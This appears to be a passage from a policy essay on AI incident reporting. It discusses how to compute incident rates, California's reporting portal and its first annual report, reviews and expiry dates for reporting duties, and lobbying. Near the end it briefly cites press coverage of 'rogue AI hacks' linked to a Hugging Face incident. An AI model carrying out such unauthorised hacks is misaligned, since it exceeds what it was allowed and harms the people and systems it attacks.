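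Abraham and colleagues make the same point about incident databases, where a rise in reports can mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that it has received more news coverage. They could calculate rates for self-driving cars because California publishes the miles that companies drive autonomously. They had no such figure for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of eight GitHub projects as a proxy. They conclude that statistical models alone can't measure the risk, and suggest that expert panels use the data to judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established. An agency could avoid much of this difficulty for chatbots by getting usage figures from the developers.

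Whoever runs the reporting system would have to choose carefully the unit used to calculate incident rates. If a hospital chatbot drafts medication orders, dosing errors should be counted per order drafted, because including conversations about appointments would make the rate look lower. For agents, it is better to count incidents per hour or per action, because an agent that works alone for ten hours has far more chances to cause harm than a chatbot that answers one question. If companies chose their own units, each would pick the one that made its product look safest.

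The state AI laws do not list usage figures among the items for an incident report. Large developers could supply these figures confidentially with the risk summaries they already send to California, and the agency could publish only the rates.

### What agencies have published about AI reports

California hasn't yet published its first official summary. Developers file their reports confidentially through a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must send the legislature its first annual report by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's official list of agency reports. The entry showed nothing filed when the list was archived in August 2026.

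The report will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it could leave out many reports from the public. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret because the reporting threshold is so high. It would help if the office published how many reports came from developers, how many came from the public, how many it reviewed and how many met the legal definition. Lawmakers could then distinguish a lack of reports from a threshold that excludes nearly everything.

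The summaries from New York and Illinois are due later, and the European Commission apparently still had no full count in November. For now, the most detailed official data on AI failures come from older systems that cover particular products, such as NHTSA's crash reports and the FDA's database of medical devices.

### Reviews, expiry dates and lobbying

A reporting duty can go out of date as models change. To keep it current, Gailmard and colleagues suggest scheduled reviews, expiry dates, and power for the agency to change the requirements by rule. Lawmakers can also update the duty through ordinary legislation, as California's have done several times with the state's data breach law, for instance to cover biometric data.

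A scheduled review needs evidence about each type of event on the list. Suppose 500 reports of one type took 3,000 hours and led to two alerts, while 20 reports of another took 120 hours and led to five. That is 1,500 hours per alert for the first type and 24 for the second. The agency should consider counting events of the first type instead of requiring a full report on each. But it shouldn't drop a type just because nobody has reported one, since a rare catastrophe may still be worth covering.

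An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider the reporting duty, but it also lets opponents end the duty by blocking a vote. A safer version would keep the general duty permanent and let the requirement to report each type of event expire unless the agency renews it.

Rules are more flexible than statutes, but they can be slow. CIRCIA's final rule reached the White House four and a half years after the law was enacted. A law that relies on rulemaking should therefore contain a basic duty that applies until the rule is ready. California's AI law does this, because its definition of a critical safety incident took effect without further rulemaking.

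Every revision also gives interested parties a chance to change the reporting duty. While the White House reviewed the CIRCIA rule, companies and trade associations could request meetings about it even though the draft was not public. The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), suggested that they discuss the rule's scope, deadlines and compliance burden. People who will be harmed by future unreported incidents don't request meetings because they don't yet know they will be affected.

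Companies sometimes lobby for wider reporting duties. OpenAI asked California for one after the Hugging Face incident, and firms that sell audits or monitoring software would gain customers from one. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, says it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the incident (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Lawmakers now want to review the law less than a year after it took effect (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

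An agency can't keep lobbyists out of a review, but it can publish a record of whom it met and what they asked for. Before the review, it can also publish how many hours of work the reports on each type of event took and how many alerts they led to. If one type had produced five alerts, each taking 1,500 hours of work, a company that called the reporting duty useless would have to account for the alerts, and a campaigner who wanted to keep it would have to justify the hours.
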